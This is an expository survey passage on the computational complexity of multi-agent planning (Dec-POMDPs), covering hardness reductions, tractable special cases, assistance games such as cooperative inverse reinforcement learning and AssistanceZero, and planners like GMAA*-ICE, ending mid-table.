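The 2000 paper shows that Dec-MDPs with three or more agents are at least as hard as two-agent Dec-POMDPs. The proof adds a third agent to a two-agent Dec-POMDP. This agent sees the whole state, so the three agents together see everything and the problem becomes a Dec-MDP. But the third agent has only one action and can't help the others, so the problem is as hard as before. Adding such an agent to a single-agent POMDP gives a two-agent Dec-MDP, which proves only that two-agent Dec-MDPs are PSPACE-hard. The paper left open whether they are NEXP-hard.

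In the 2002 version, Bernstein and colleagues proved that they are. The difficulty was that the state has to record how the positions compare, and at least one agent now has to see that record. An agent that knew the positions were neighbours before choosing its tile could tailor its answer to that pair. The new game therefore compares the positions only after the agents have named their tiles. The agents then repeat their positions bit by bit, and the game computes the comparison from their replies.

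An agent could then lie about its position to avoid a check. To prevent this, the environment chooses and stores one bit of each agent's position at the start, and gives a reward of −1 if the agent later repeats that bit incorrectly. The agent does not know which bit is stored, so on the 4 × 4 grid, an agent that lies about one of its four bits gets caught with probability 1/4. Since no reward is positive, any chance of getting caught makes the expected total negative.

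Some agent has to see the remembered bits, so the environment shows each agent the bit from its partner's position. If that bit differs from the corresponding bit of the agent's own position, the agent knows that the two positions are different. If the bits match, the positions might be equal, and then the agent's tile can depend only on its own position. Neighbouring positions always have at least one bit in common, so every rule about neighbours is still tested in cases where both agents must follow the same tiling.

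### Even one decision is hard

Planning for a team can be hard even when each agent acts only once. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (1982) considers two agents that each make one observation and one decision. For every pair of observations, a table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions. The problem is to determine whether the agents can always choose an acceptable pair without communicating.

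If each agent has two options, an algorithm can determine in linear time whether the agents can avoid every unacceptable pair of decisions. For each observation that an agent could make, a true-or-false variable represents which option it would choose. Each unacceptable pair of decisions rules out one combination of values for two variables, so the problem is an instance of 2SAT, a logic problem with fast algorithms. If one agent has three options instead of two, the problem is NP-complete.

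Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that planning for a team whose members each have two options is easy only if the team must never fail. In one of their problems, two sensors each take a reading and send a single bit to a centre, which declares a signal present only if both bits are 1. It is easy to find out whether the sensors can avoid all errors, but finding out whether they can keep the probability of error below a given level is NP-complete, even when the two readings together are always enough to tell whether there is a signal.

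Tsitsiklis and Athans prove that choosing the best joint prescription at a single belief is NP-hard, even with two agents, two actions each and costs of only 0 or 1. Therefore, no solver can always perform an exact backup in time polynomial in the length of the belief unless P equals NP.

The difficulty has been traced to pairs of rules that neither agent can improve alone. Finding such a pair is relatively easy, but there is no simple test of whether it is the best pair for the team. Alternating maximization can get stuck at such a pair even when a better one exists.

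Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis later proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's counterexample is NP-complete. In the original, a well-known problem in control theory, one controller adjusts a quantity and a second must correct it after seeing only a noisy signal of the result.

### A formula as a game

Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs*, give a reduction from 3SAT that is easy to follow by hand. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses can all be true at once, where each clause is three statements about variables joined by "or". Two such clauses are "$z_1$ or not $z_2$ or $z_3$" and "$z_2$ or $z_4$ or not $z_1$".

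Nature picks one of the six statements at random. Player 1 sees which variable the statement mentions, but not which clause it comes from, and says "true" or "false". Player 2 sees the clause, but not which of its three statements nature picked, and names one of them. The team's payoff is 3 if player 2 names nature's statement and player 1's answer makes it true, and 0 otherwise.

| Nature's statement | Player 1 sees | Player 2 sees | The team is paid 3 if player 1 says | and player 2 names |
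|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $z_1$ | Clause 1 | true | $z_1$ |
| not $z_2$ | $z_2$ | Clause 1 | false | not $z_2$ |
| $z_3$ | $z_3$ | Clause 1 | true | $z_3$ |
| $z_2$ | $z_2$ | Clause 2 | true | $z_2$ |
| $z_4$ | $z_4$ | Clause 2 | true | $z_4$ |
| not $z_1$ | $z_1$ | Clause 2 | false | not $z_1$ |

A prescription for player 1 assigns true or false to every variable, and a prescription for player 2 picks one statement from every clause. If player 1 makes $z_1$ and $z_2$ true, player 2 can pick $z_1$ for clause 1 and $z_2$ for clause 2. The team then earns a payoff in two of the six cases, and its average payoff is 1, the maximum.

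With $n$ clauses, each clause that player 1's assignment satisfies adds $1/n$ to the average payoff. The best expected payoff is therefore the largest fraction of the clauses that one assignment can satisfy, and it reaches 1 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula. For a formula with 50 variables and 100 clauses, a table of 1,800 payoffs describes the game completely, but there are about $5.8 \times 10^{62}$ joint prescriptions.

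The difficulty depends on nature's move. Without it, the players could find the highest payoff in the table and agree to play the actions that lead to it. Chu and Halpern show that the problem stays NP-complete even when the players have little uncertainty, with each player's observation leaving at most three possible situations.

### Why the same kind of game can be in NP or NEXP

Finding a team's best joint policy is NP-complete in Chu and Halpern's formulation and NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP, because the two inputs describe the game differently. Chu and Halpern measure difficulty against the size of the game tree, which lists every way the game can go. Every local state appears in the tree, so a joint policy is no longer than the input, and a computer can check its value in polynomial time. A Dec-POMDP gives only the rules for a single step, and the tree they generate can be exponentially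 larger than that description.

One can also list the expected payoff of every joint policy in advance. Finding the best is then trivial, but the list can be exponentially longer than the tree. The tiling game with three tile types illustrates all three descriptions:

| How the input describes the game | Size for a 4 × 4 grid | Size for a 1,024 × 1,024 grid | Complexity in the size of the input |
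|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for one step | 8 coin flips | 40 coin flips | NEXP-complete |
| Full game tree | 2,304 endings | about $10^{13}$ endings | NP-complete |
| Payoff of every joint policy | about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ entries | a number of entries with about a million digits | Trivial |

Writing the game out in a longer form therefore gives the algorithm more input to read, which makes the problem look easier without making it faster to solve.

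### Near-optimal policies

The tiling proof does not show that it is hard to find a policy almost as good as the best one, because a single mistake in a large grid lowers the team's expected reward very little. If every tiling of a grid $n$ squares wide breaks at least one rule, the expected reward is below 0, but it may be only $1/n^4$ below. When $n$ is 1,024, that is less than one trillionth.

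Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003), in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, closed this gap by modelling teams as multi-prover interactive protocols, in which a questioner interrogates several provers who cannot talk to each other and checks whether their answers are consistent. Babai, Fortnow and Lund had proved in 1991 that every problem in NEXP has such a protocol with two provers. If the true answer is yes, the provers can always convince the questioner, and if it is no, they rarely can. A near-optimal strategy would therefore be enough to tell the two cases apart. Rabinovich and colleagues conclude that approximation cannot lower some complexity bounds.

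When the input is the full game tree, it is also NP-hard to find a joint policy that achieves a fixed fraction of the best value. Chu and Halpern note that the proof is essentially the same as for the exact problem.

### Games without a last step

Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can answer the threshold question in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable for POMDPs under several ways of adding up the rewards. A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the problem is undecidable for Dec-POMDPs too. It is also undecidable for Dec-MDPs, because adding a dummy agent that sees the state and has no influence turns a POMDP into a Dec-MDP.

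If the rewards are not discounted, even finding an approximate answer is undecidable. Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards far in the future add very little to the total. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards after the first 44 steps add up to less than 0.1. The planner can therefore ignore those later steps, but it still has to solve a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP for the first 44.

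### Proof and conjecture

No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the Dec-POMDP, and the proof does not depend on any unproved assumption. Such an algorithm would solve every problem in NEXP in polynomial time, including every problem in EXP, but P and EXP provably differ. No comparable theorem exists for the single-agent POMDP because nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ, though a polynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs would astonish theorists.

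No one has proved that planning for a team takes more than exponential time, but it does if EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists believe. Bernstein and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the problem most likely takes doubly exponential time, which is roughly what trying every joint policy takes. In the 2002 version, they claim only that it takes "super-exponential" time if EXP and NEXP differ. The later claim is more careful because that assumption would not rule out an algorithm that took $2^{n^{\log n}}$ steps, which is slower than any exponential algorithm but far faster than a doubly exponential one.

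All these results concern the worst case, and a particular team problem may be much easier than one built to encode a tiling puzzle. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledged that average performance may matter more in practice, but it is harder to analyse. Chu and Halpern took some hope from researchers' success in solving many instances of other NP-complete problems.

### Why the exact conversion does not get around this

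Any common-payoff game can be converted exactly into a POMDP, and POMDPs are in PSPACE, but this does not imply that Dec-POMDPs are too. The memory needed to solve a POMDP is polynomial in the size of that POMDP, and the public POMDP produced by the conversion can be exponentially larger than the original game. For the tiling game on a grid 1,024 squares wide, the number of joint prescriptions alone has about a million digits.

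Suppose an efficient algorithm could convert every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size. One could then solve any NEXP problem with polynomial memory by turning it into a Dec-POMDP, converting that into a POMDP and solving the POMDP. That would make NEXP equal to PSPACE, and also to EXP, which lies between them. Garrido-Merchán concludes that exact conversions must be exponentially large unless these classes are equal. This result is conditional because nobody has proved that PSPACE and NEXP differ, so Bernstein and colleagues called their theorem stronger evidence against an efficient conversion, not a disproof.

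Rearranging the POMDP only moves the difficulty elsewhere. For example, the coordinator could fill in its joint prescription one entry at a time, choosing among three actions at each step. On the 1,024 × 1,024 grid, it would then need 2,097,152 steps for what was a single decision.

### Faster algorithms for some POMDPs

The same reasoning applies to a recent advance in single-agent planning. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) presents an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial rather than exponential time when the observations are informative enough. Quasi-polynomial time grows roughly like $K^{\log K}$, where $K$ is the size of the problem. For $K = 1{,}000$, with logarithms to base 2, this is about $10^{30}$, compared with about $10^{301}$ for $2^K$.

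A POMDP is called $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. For instance, if each observation can come from at most $m$ states, a uniformly random guess among those states is right with probability at least $1/m$. Computing the largest $\rho$ for which a POMDP is $\rho$-decodable takes polynomial time.

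A correct guess would let the planner discard everything that came before it. The planner cannot identify which guesses were correct, but over enough steps at least one almost certainly was. If $\rho = 0.2$, the probability that 21 consecutive guesses all fail is below 1%. The planner therefore keeps a recent stretch of actions, observations and guesses, and a probability distribution over when the last correct guess occurred. It rounds these probabilities to limit the number of cases, then solves the resulting problem by working backwards from the last step.

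The algorithm finds a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Apart from a factor that is polynomial in the size of the input, it takes at most

$$\left(\frac{C_1\, A\,O\,S\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2 \log(C_3 H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

steps. Here $A$, $O$ and $S$ are the numbers of actions, observations and states, $H$ is the horizon, and $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants. A substantially faster algorithm is unlikely. Golowich and colleagues had proved in 2022 that the exponent must grow with $\log K$ for a family of POMDPs that are also decodable. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly states that 3SAT takes exponential time.

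In a public POMDP, $A$ is the number of joint prescriptions and $S$ is the number of hidden histories. A bound that is quasi-polynomial in $A$ is therefore still at least exponential in the number of local states.

The public POMDP is also hard to decode because the coordinator sees little. Without public observations, it has to use the same guessing rule every time, so at least one of the $S$ possible histories gets a probability of at most $1/S$. Dec-Tiger has 512 possible histories at its fifth decision, so $\rho$ is at most 1/512, which multiplies the exponent by at least 512.

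Finding the best joint policy for two separate agents is NEXP-complete even in a Dec-MDP, where their observations together always reveal the state. A planner that pooled those observations could decode the state perfectly, with $\rho = 1$.

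## Which restrictions make the problem easier?

Planning for a team is NEXP-complete in the worst case, but real teams often have structure that the worst case lacks. Their members may be able to talk freely, for example, or may all be identical. With $N$ agents that have $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ local states each, the coordinator has $|A|^{N|S|}$ joint prescriptions, and different restrictions shrink different parts of this number:

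| Restriction | Effect on $\lvert A\rvert^{N\lvert S\rvert}$ |
|---|---|
| Free, instant communication | $\lvert S\rvert$ falls to 1 |
| Agents that affect each other only through the reward and together see the state | $\lvert S\rvert$ stops growing with time |
| Interchangeable agents | $N$ leaves the exponent |
| No chance events after the start | $\lvert S\rvert$ cannot exceed the number of starting states |
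| One agent knows everything the other knows | $\lvert S\rvert$ is 1 for one agent, and a solver can fill in the other's prescription one entry at a time |

### Agents that can talk freely

With free, instant communication, the problem becomes an MPOMDP, and the coordinator has only $|A|^N$ joint prescriptions, one for each joint action. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011; first published 2004) point out in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that if the shared observations also reveal the full state, the team faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which is P-complete.

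This restriction excludes any channel where sending a message reduces the shared reward. With such a channel, the agents have to decide when to send messages, and they have private information between them. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding one leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied. Adding one cannot make the worst case easier, because the penalty could be so large that the agents never send any messages.

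### Agents that affect each other only through the reward

In Goldman and Zilberstein's main example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each robot knows its own position but cannot see the other. A move sometimes fails and leaves the robot where it was. The problem meets three conditions:

- Transitions are independent. The state splits into two parts, $s = (s_1, s_2)$, and $P(s' \mid s, a) = P_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\,P_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2)$.
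- Observations are independent. What a robot observes depends only on its own action and its own part of the state.
- The robots' observations together reveal the full state, which makes the problem a Dec-MDP.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that under these conditions, each agent knows its own part of the state exactly and can act optimally using only that part and the current step number. Nothing robot 1 does or sees depends on where robot 2 is. Robot 1 therefore has the same belief about its partner whichever route it took to its current cell, so it can forget the route.

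A prescription takes much less memory when it depends on a robot's current cell instead of its full history. On a 4 × 4 grid, a robot that has attempted 29 moves can have up to $2^{29}$, or about 537 million, histories, since each move either succeeded or failed. But it can be in only 16 cells, so its prescription needs only 16 entries.

A table with one action for each cell and step now describes a robot's whole policy. The table is short and takes polynomial time to evaluate, so the problem is in NP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had already shown that a single decision by two agents can be NP-hard, so the problem is NP-complete. The number of joint prescriptions at each step no longer grows with time, but it is still exponential in the number of cells. With five actions (four moves and staying put), the two robots have $5^{32}$, or about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$, joint prescriptions at each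 step.

Small changes to the example break the conditions. If both robots can push the same obstacle, their transitions depend on each other. If one robot can switch on a light that changes what the other sees, their observations depend on each other. If terrain that neither robot can sense affects their movement, their observations no longer reveal the full state. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence makes the problem any easier when the observations don't reveal the full state. They conjectured that an agent would then need its entire sequence of observations.

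The exponent disappears if the robots also have a single meeting place, every move has the same penalty, and the only other reward is for being there together at the end. Each robot should then take the route with the fewest expected steps, which it can find by solving its own Markov decision process. At each step, this takes 80 comparisons per robot (five actions in each of 16 cells) instead of a search through $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ joint prescriptions.

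When there are several possible meeting places, a robot whose moves keep failing might do better to head for a different one, even though it cannot tell its partner. Goldman and Zilberstein give an exact condition under which switching is never worthwhile. If it holds, the designer can plan for each meeting place separately and choose the best.

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Dec-MDP | NEXP-complete |
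| Dec-MDP with a goal | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| The same, with several goals, equal action costs and no reason to switch | P-complete |

Giving the agents a goal does not by itself make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein add a goal state to the end of the tiling game, and the agents reach it only if their tiles pass the checks. The resulting problem is goal-oriented but just as hard as the original.

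### Interchangeable agents

In a large team of identical agents, the outcome may depend only on how many agents take each action. If 8 of 12 agents choose action $a$ and the other 4 choose $b$, there are 495 ways to assign the actions, and all of them have the same effect. A planner can replace these 495 table entries with one entry for the histogram (8, 4). The 4,096 joint actions of the 12 agents reduce to 13 histograms.

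The size of the game's tables is polynomial in the number of agents if the team divides into a fixed number of groups, such as scouts and carriers, whose members are interchangeable. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* states two conditions for interchangeability. The agents in a group must have the same actions and observations, and swapping the actions or observations of any two of them must not change the transition probabilities, the observation probabilities or the reward.

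An earlier method by Braun and colleagues used these histograms to build policies as well, which made the number of policies very large. The method treats the whole group as one agent that sees a histogram of observations and chooses a histogram of actions. With 12 agents, two actions and two observations, there are 13 histograms of each kind. A policy for two decisions needs one choice at the start and one for each of the 13 possible observation histograms, so there are $13^{14}$ policies. Many of these would be useless to a team that cannot communicate, because no agent knows how many of its teammates made each observation.

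Each of the 12 agents has the same 8 policies for two decisions. The planner only has to decide how many agents follow each policy, which leaves 50,388 possibilities.

| What the planner counts | Team policies, two decisions | Team policies, three decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it lists each agent's policy) | about $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ | about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Actions and observations | about $3.9 \times 10^{15}$ | about $7 \times 10^{203}$ |
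| Agents following each policy | 50,388 | about $6.7 \times 10^{16}$ |

In general, if each of $N$ agents has $P$ policies, counting reduces the number of combinations from $P^N$ to

$$\binom{N+P-1}{P-1}.$$

For a fixed number of policies $P$, the number of combinations grows polynomially with the number of agents $N$. With 8 policies and 120 agents, there are about 89 billion combinations instead of $2.3 \times 10^{108}$.

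The polynomial bound requires the number of groups, the sets of actions and observations, and the horizon to be fixed, because the polynomial's degree is $P-1$ and $P$ grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. The degree is 7 for two decisions and 127 for three.

Counting also helps very little when a small team has a lot of private information. Two interchangeable players with 12 items and 12 words have $12^{12}$ prescriptions each, and counting only halves the number of combinations. The same paper works through Dec-Tiger and finds that the method helps only when there are many agents.

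### No chance events after the start

A robot may not know whether a door is open, but if it can check reliably and its moves always succeed, the only uncertainty is about the starting state. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of such robots.

If only the starting state is random, each starting state leads to exactly one history once the earlier prescriptions are fixed. An agent therefore has no more possible local states at each step than there are starting states. A joint policy needs at most one entry per agent, step and starting state, and simulating it from every starting state gives its value. The problem is therefore in NP if the input lists the starting states. It remains NP-hard because the one-decision problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis needs no chance events after the agents observe.

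The list of starting states can be long, though. If each of 14 roads may be open or closed, there are 16,384 of them. You and colleagues stress that an exact planner still faces an exponentially growing number of joint histories. Their solver, IDPP, avoids this by using alternating maximization:

1. It gives each agent an initial policy, computed as if the other agents could see the full state.
2. It picks one agent and holds the others' policies fixed. Each policy is a finite-state controller, a set of nodes with an action at each node and a rule for moving to another node after each observation.
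3. It builds the POMDP that the chosen agent faces. The hidden state consists of the state of the world, the other agents' current nodes and the chosen agent's latest observation.
4. It solves this POMDP, updates the agent's policy and moves on to another agent, until the team's value stops changing.

You et al. prove that the POMDP in step 3 is also deterministic. The agent can only rule possibilities out, so the number of states it considers possible never grows, which a specialised solver can exploit. The POMDP's actions are the agent's own five actions, not prescriptions.

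The tests of IDPP used two problems, each with two robots. In the traveller problem, the robots cross a grid of roads, some of which may be closed. A robot can see that a road is closed only when it reaches one end of it, but it can also learn from watching where the other robot goes. In the collecting problem, the robots carry boxes to marked squares and see only the cells around them. The table compares IDPP with the better of two earlier planners, InfJESP and MCJESP, which also improve one agent at a time but use general POMDP solvers.

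| Problem | States | IDPP's return (seconds) | Better earlier planner's return (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, 5 uncertain roads | 2,600 | 912.71 (1.8) | 918.37 (23.8) |
| Traveller, 8 uncertain roads | 65,500 | 867.58 (15.3) | 743.76 (197.6) |
| Traveller, 12 uncertain roads | 1.05 million | 798.47 (570.8) | 459.64 (1,381.3) |
| Traveller, 14 uncertain roads | over 10 million | 873.16 (1,706.6) | 531.13 (4,115.8) |
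| Collecting, 2 boxes | 4,700 | 184.42 (2.4) | 186.39 (44.6) |
| Collecting, 3 boxes | 52,900 | 267.71 (44.6) | 252.97 (628.8) |
| Collecting, 4 boxes | 2.82 million | 315.56 (4,662.3) | 237.09 (8,509.6) |

InfJESP did slightly better on the smallest version of each problem and could not solve the others. MAA*, a search method that guarantees an optimal policy, ran out of memory on the smallest traveller problem with a horizon of only ten steps. So nobody knows how far IDPP's results on the large problems are from optimal.

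IDPP stops at a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. Such a policy can be suboptimal. The bit-naming game works as an example because nothing in it is random once the agents have their bits. In step 1, each agent's initial policy assumes a partner that sees both bits and always answers correctly. Each of the agent's four rules then wins half the time, so the solver could choose "always say 0" for both agents. Alternating maximization can then get stuck at half the optimal value.

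Noisy sensors and unreliable movements fall outside this class, and You and colleagues advise against using IDPP for them.

### When one agent knows everything the other knows

In an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed these games as a model of how a machine can learn what a person wants. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, so the goal is the only private information.

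The robot therefore has one local state, and the human has one for each of the $|G|$ possible goals. The coordinator chooses a prescription for the human and an ordinary action for the robot, which gives it

$$|A_H|^{|G|} \times |A_R|$$

actions, where $|A_H|$ and $|A_R|$ are the numbers of actions available to the human and the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator's hidden state need contain only the state of the world and the goal, not a whole history, and that in some optimal pair of policies the robot's choices depend only on the state of the world and its belief about the goal. The problem is much easier than a general Dec-POMDP, but they warn that the coordinator still has far more actions than either player. With three actions per player and 20 goals, the coordinator has more than 10 billion actions.

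### Choosing the human's action goal by goal

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid listing the human's prescriptions. Their changed Bellman update fixes the robot's plan first and then works out the human's best reply. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a_R$ for the robot now and a rule $v$, which gives the plan to follow next after each possible action by the human. The value of plan $\sigma$ in state $s$, which includes the goal, is

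$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)\, \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s').$$

The maximum is over the human's single actions, and the solver computes it separately for each goal. To see why this is enough, fix the robot's plan and the state of the world, and let $f(g, a)$ be the value when the goal is $g$ and the human takes action $a$. If the robot's belief gives goal $g$ probability $b(g)$, a prescription $\delta$ for the human is worth $\sum_g b(g) f(g, \delta(g))$. Each entry of $\delta$ appears in only one term of this sum, so

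$$\max_{\delta} \sum_g b(g)\, f(g, \delta(g)) = \sum_g b(g) \max_a f(g, a).$$

With ten goals and ten actions, the right-hand side takes 100 evaluations, while the left-hand side compares 10 billion prescriptions.

The entries depend on one another until the robot's plan is fixed. If the human changes what it does for one goal, the robot should interpret that action differently, which may change how it should respond when the human has another goal. The solver therefore tries different plans for the robot. The human can find its best reply to any plan because it knows everything the robot knows and can predict each response. If the robot had private readings, its plans would have to cover every possible reading, and the number of plans would grow exponentially with the number of readings.

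Malik and colleagues prove that the changed update still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for one exact backup by a factor of $|A_H|^{|G|}$. The human's actions are the robot's observations, so an exact backup that starts with $|\Gamma|$ old plans can still generate up to $|A_R|\,|\Gamma|^{|A_H|}$ new ones, which is exponential in the number of human actions.

They tested the update on a cooking game in which the human wants a particular recipe. At each step, the human and the robot can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and they earn 1 if they make the right dish. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, and exact value iteration took the following times:

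| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update (seconds) | Changed update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 81 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.307 |

With three recipes, the changed update was about 3,500 times faster. Adding a third ingredient slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, as expected from the remaining exponent. With the third ingredient, the changed update took five seconds, and the standard update did not finish in two hours.

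The change also improved approximate solvers. With five ingredients, standard PBVI, a point-based solver, still had a value of 0 after an hour, while the changed version reached the maximum of 0.9025 with five, six and seven ingredients. In a game with four ingredients and four recipes, POMCP averaged 0.429 after 30,000 simulations with the standard update and 0.631 with the changed one. The largest game solved had about $10^{10}$ states.

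### Teaching the robot

The optimal policies in these games often have the human teach the robot. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (one unit of meat and two of bread) or a soup (one unit of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes). The robot starts by preparing meat. If the human prepares bread at the same time, the robot learns little, because both dishes need bread.

In the optimal solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here the robot infers from it that the human wants a sandwich, and both then prepare bread. When the human instead acted as if cooking alone, the team failed to make the right dish up to half the time.

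But a designer cannot choose a real person's policy. The person may use a different signal from the one in the robot's plan or may not signal at all. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a common-payoff game as one planner's problem preserves the best value but doesn't determine which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. Malik and colleagues partly allow for human error by replacing the maximum in their update with an average over the human's actions that gives better actions more weight. The solver can still handle each goal separately.

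In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the team made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught the robot, even if the human sometimes made mistakes. The rate fell to about 70% when the human acted as if alone, and to about 40% when the human also made mistakes. These figures are averages over robots trained with different models of the human.

A pilot study with 12 people compared the robot that expected teaching with one that assumed the person was acting alone. The robot that expected teaching did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, but the two did about equally well when there were two, three or four. Participants knew which robot expected them to teach it, so the study does not show that people would teach a robot without being told that it expects them to.

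### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) later applied assistance games to a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the design. Each design is a possible goal, and there are more than $10^{400}$ of them, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are usually valid.

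Even the changed Bellman update could not go through $10^{400}$ goals one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing a model of the human in advance. The human becomes part of the environment, and the assistant faces a POMDP in which it chooses only its own actions. They also train a neural network to predict the design block by block. For each of the 1,100 positions, the network gives a probability for each of ten block types, so the assistant's estimate of the goal consists of 11,000 numbers instead of $10^{400}$.

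A single network predicts what the human will do next, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how much reward will follow. A tree search uses these outputs to choose the assistant's action, and the network then learns from the results. Because the model of the human is fixed, the method looks for the best response to that model rather than the best pair of policies, so it never searches for a better way for the human to signal the design.

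The quality of the model is therefore important. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and trained a model to imitate them. It predicted their actions well but built more slowly than they did. Adding a tree search to the imitation model brought its speed close to theirs. They tested assistants with both models:

| Human model | Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
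|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO, a common learning algorithm that does not plan ahead, did not help at all in its basic form. Laidlaw and colleagues think this is because an assistant that does not yet know the design usually places blocks wrongly, so it mostly learns to build nothing. The best version added extra reward signals, which only partly fixed this.

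Real people also needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones.

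## How do planners built for teams avoid listing every joint prescription?

Even if a team fits none of these restrictions, its planner doesn't have to list every joint prescription. A joint prescription is a table with one action for each local state of each agent. Planners built for teams shorten this table by merging local states, or fill it in piece by piece and drop bad choices early.

### Merging local states that imply the same beliefs

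Suppose that in the bit-naming game, each agent also tosses a coin in private before it answers. Each agent now has four local states instead of two, so the coordinator has 256 joint prescriptions instead of 16. But the coin doesn't affect the reward, and it gives an agent no information about either bit or its partner's coin. A planner can therefore merge "0 and heads" with "0 and tails", do the same for 1, and return to 16 joint prescriptions.

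Oliehoek and colleagues give a test for when merging is safe. Two histories $\theta_i$ and $\theta_i'$ of agent $i$ can merge if

$$P(s, \theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i) = P(s, \theta_{-i} \mid \theta_i')$$

for every state $s$ and every combination $\theta_{-i}$ of the other agents' histories. The partners' future actions depend only on their histories and on what they observe later. So whatever policies the partners follow, the same plan is best for agent $i$ after both histories, and some optimal joint policy treats the two alike. This kind of merging is known as lossless clustering. Unlike a multiagent belief, the probabilities in the test depend only on the prescriptions that the planner has already fixed.

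In the original bit-naming game, the test correctly merges nothing. An agent that sees 0 and an agent that sees 1 have the same beliefs about the partner's bit but different beliefs about the state, because the state includes the agent's own bit. If an agent had to answer the same way in both cases, the team would win only 1/4 of the time.

Dec-Tiger is a better case for merging. If both agents have listened twice, "left, then right" and "right, then left" imply the same beliefs about the tiger and about what the partner heard. As long as both agents keep listening, only the number of times an agent has heard "left" matters:

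| Decision | Local states per agent | After merging | Joint prescriptions | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6,561 | 729 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 43,046,721 | 6,561 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | about $1.9 \times 10^{15}$ | 59,049 |

If two histories pass the test, they still pass it after the same further action and observation. The planner can therefore extend the merged histories from the previous step instead of listing every history and then comparing them, which would save little because the full list grows exponentially.

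### Creating the best candidates first

Oliehoek and colleagues added merging to multi-agent A*, which searches over partial joint policies and runs faster with the MPOMDP bound. The search keeps these partial policies in a queue and always extends the one with the highest upper bound. Merging reduces the number of extensions, but the plain search still creates one for every remaining joint prescription.

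The full planner, GMAA*-ICE, creates extensions one at a time, starting with the best. Suppose a partial policy has a bound of 7 and its best extension has a bound of 6. The planner adds that extension to the queue and puts the original policy back with a bound of 6, since none of its other extensions can do better. If the first extension leads only to policies with a bound of 4, the planner returns to the original and creates its second-best extension. It creates the rest only if their bounds are high enough.

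To find the best extension without listing them all, the planner runs a second search inside the first. The inner search fixes a joint action for one combination of local states at a time. For the remaining combinations, the planner assumes the agents could share their observations, which gives an upper bound.

On Dec-Tiger with a horizon of four, the plain search took 563 seconds. Merging cut this to 0.27 seconds, and the full planner needed at most 0.01. The next table gives the longest horizon that each version solved optimally within an hour and 2 GB of memory:

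| Problem | States | Plain search | With merging | GMAA*-ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
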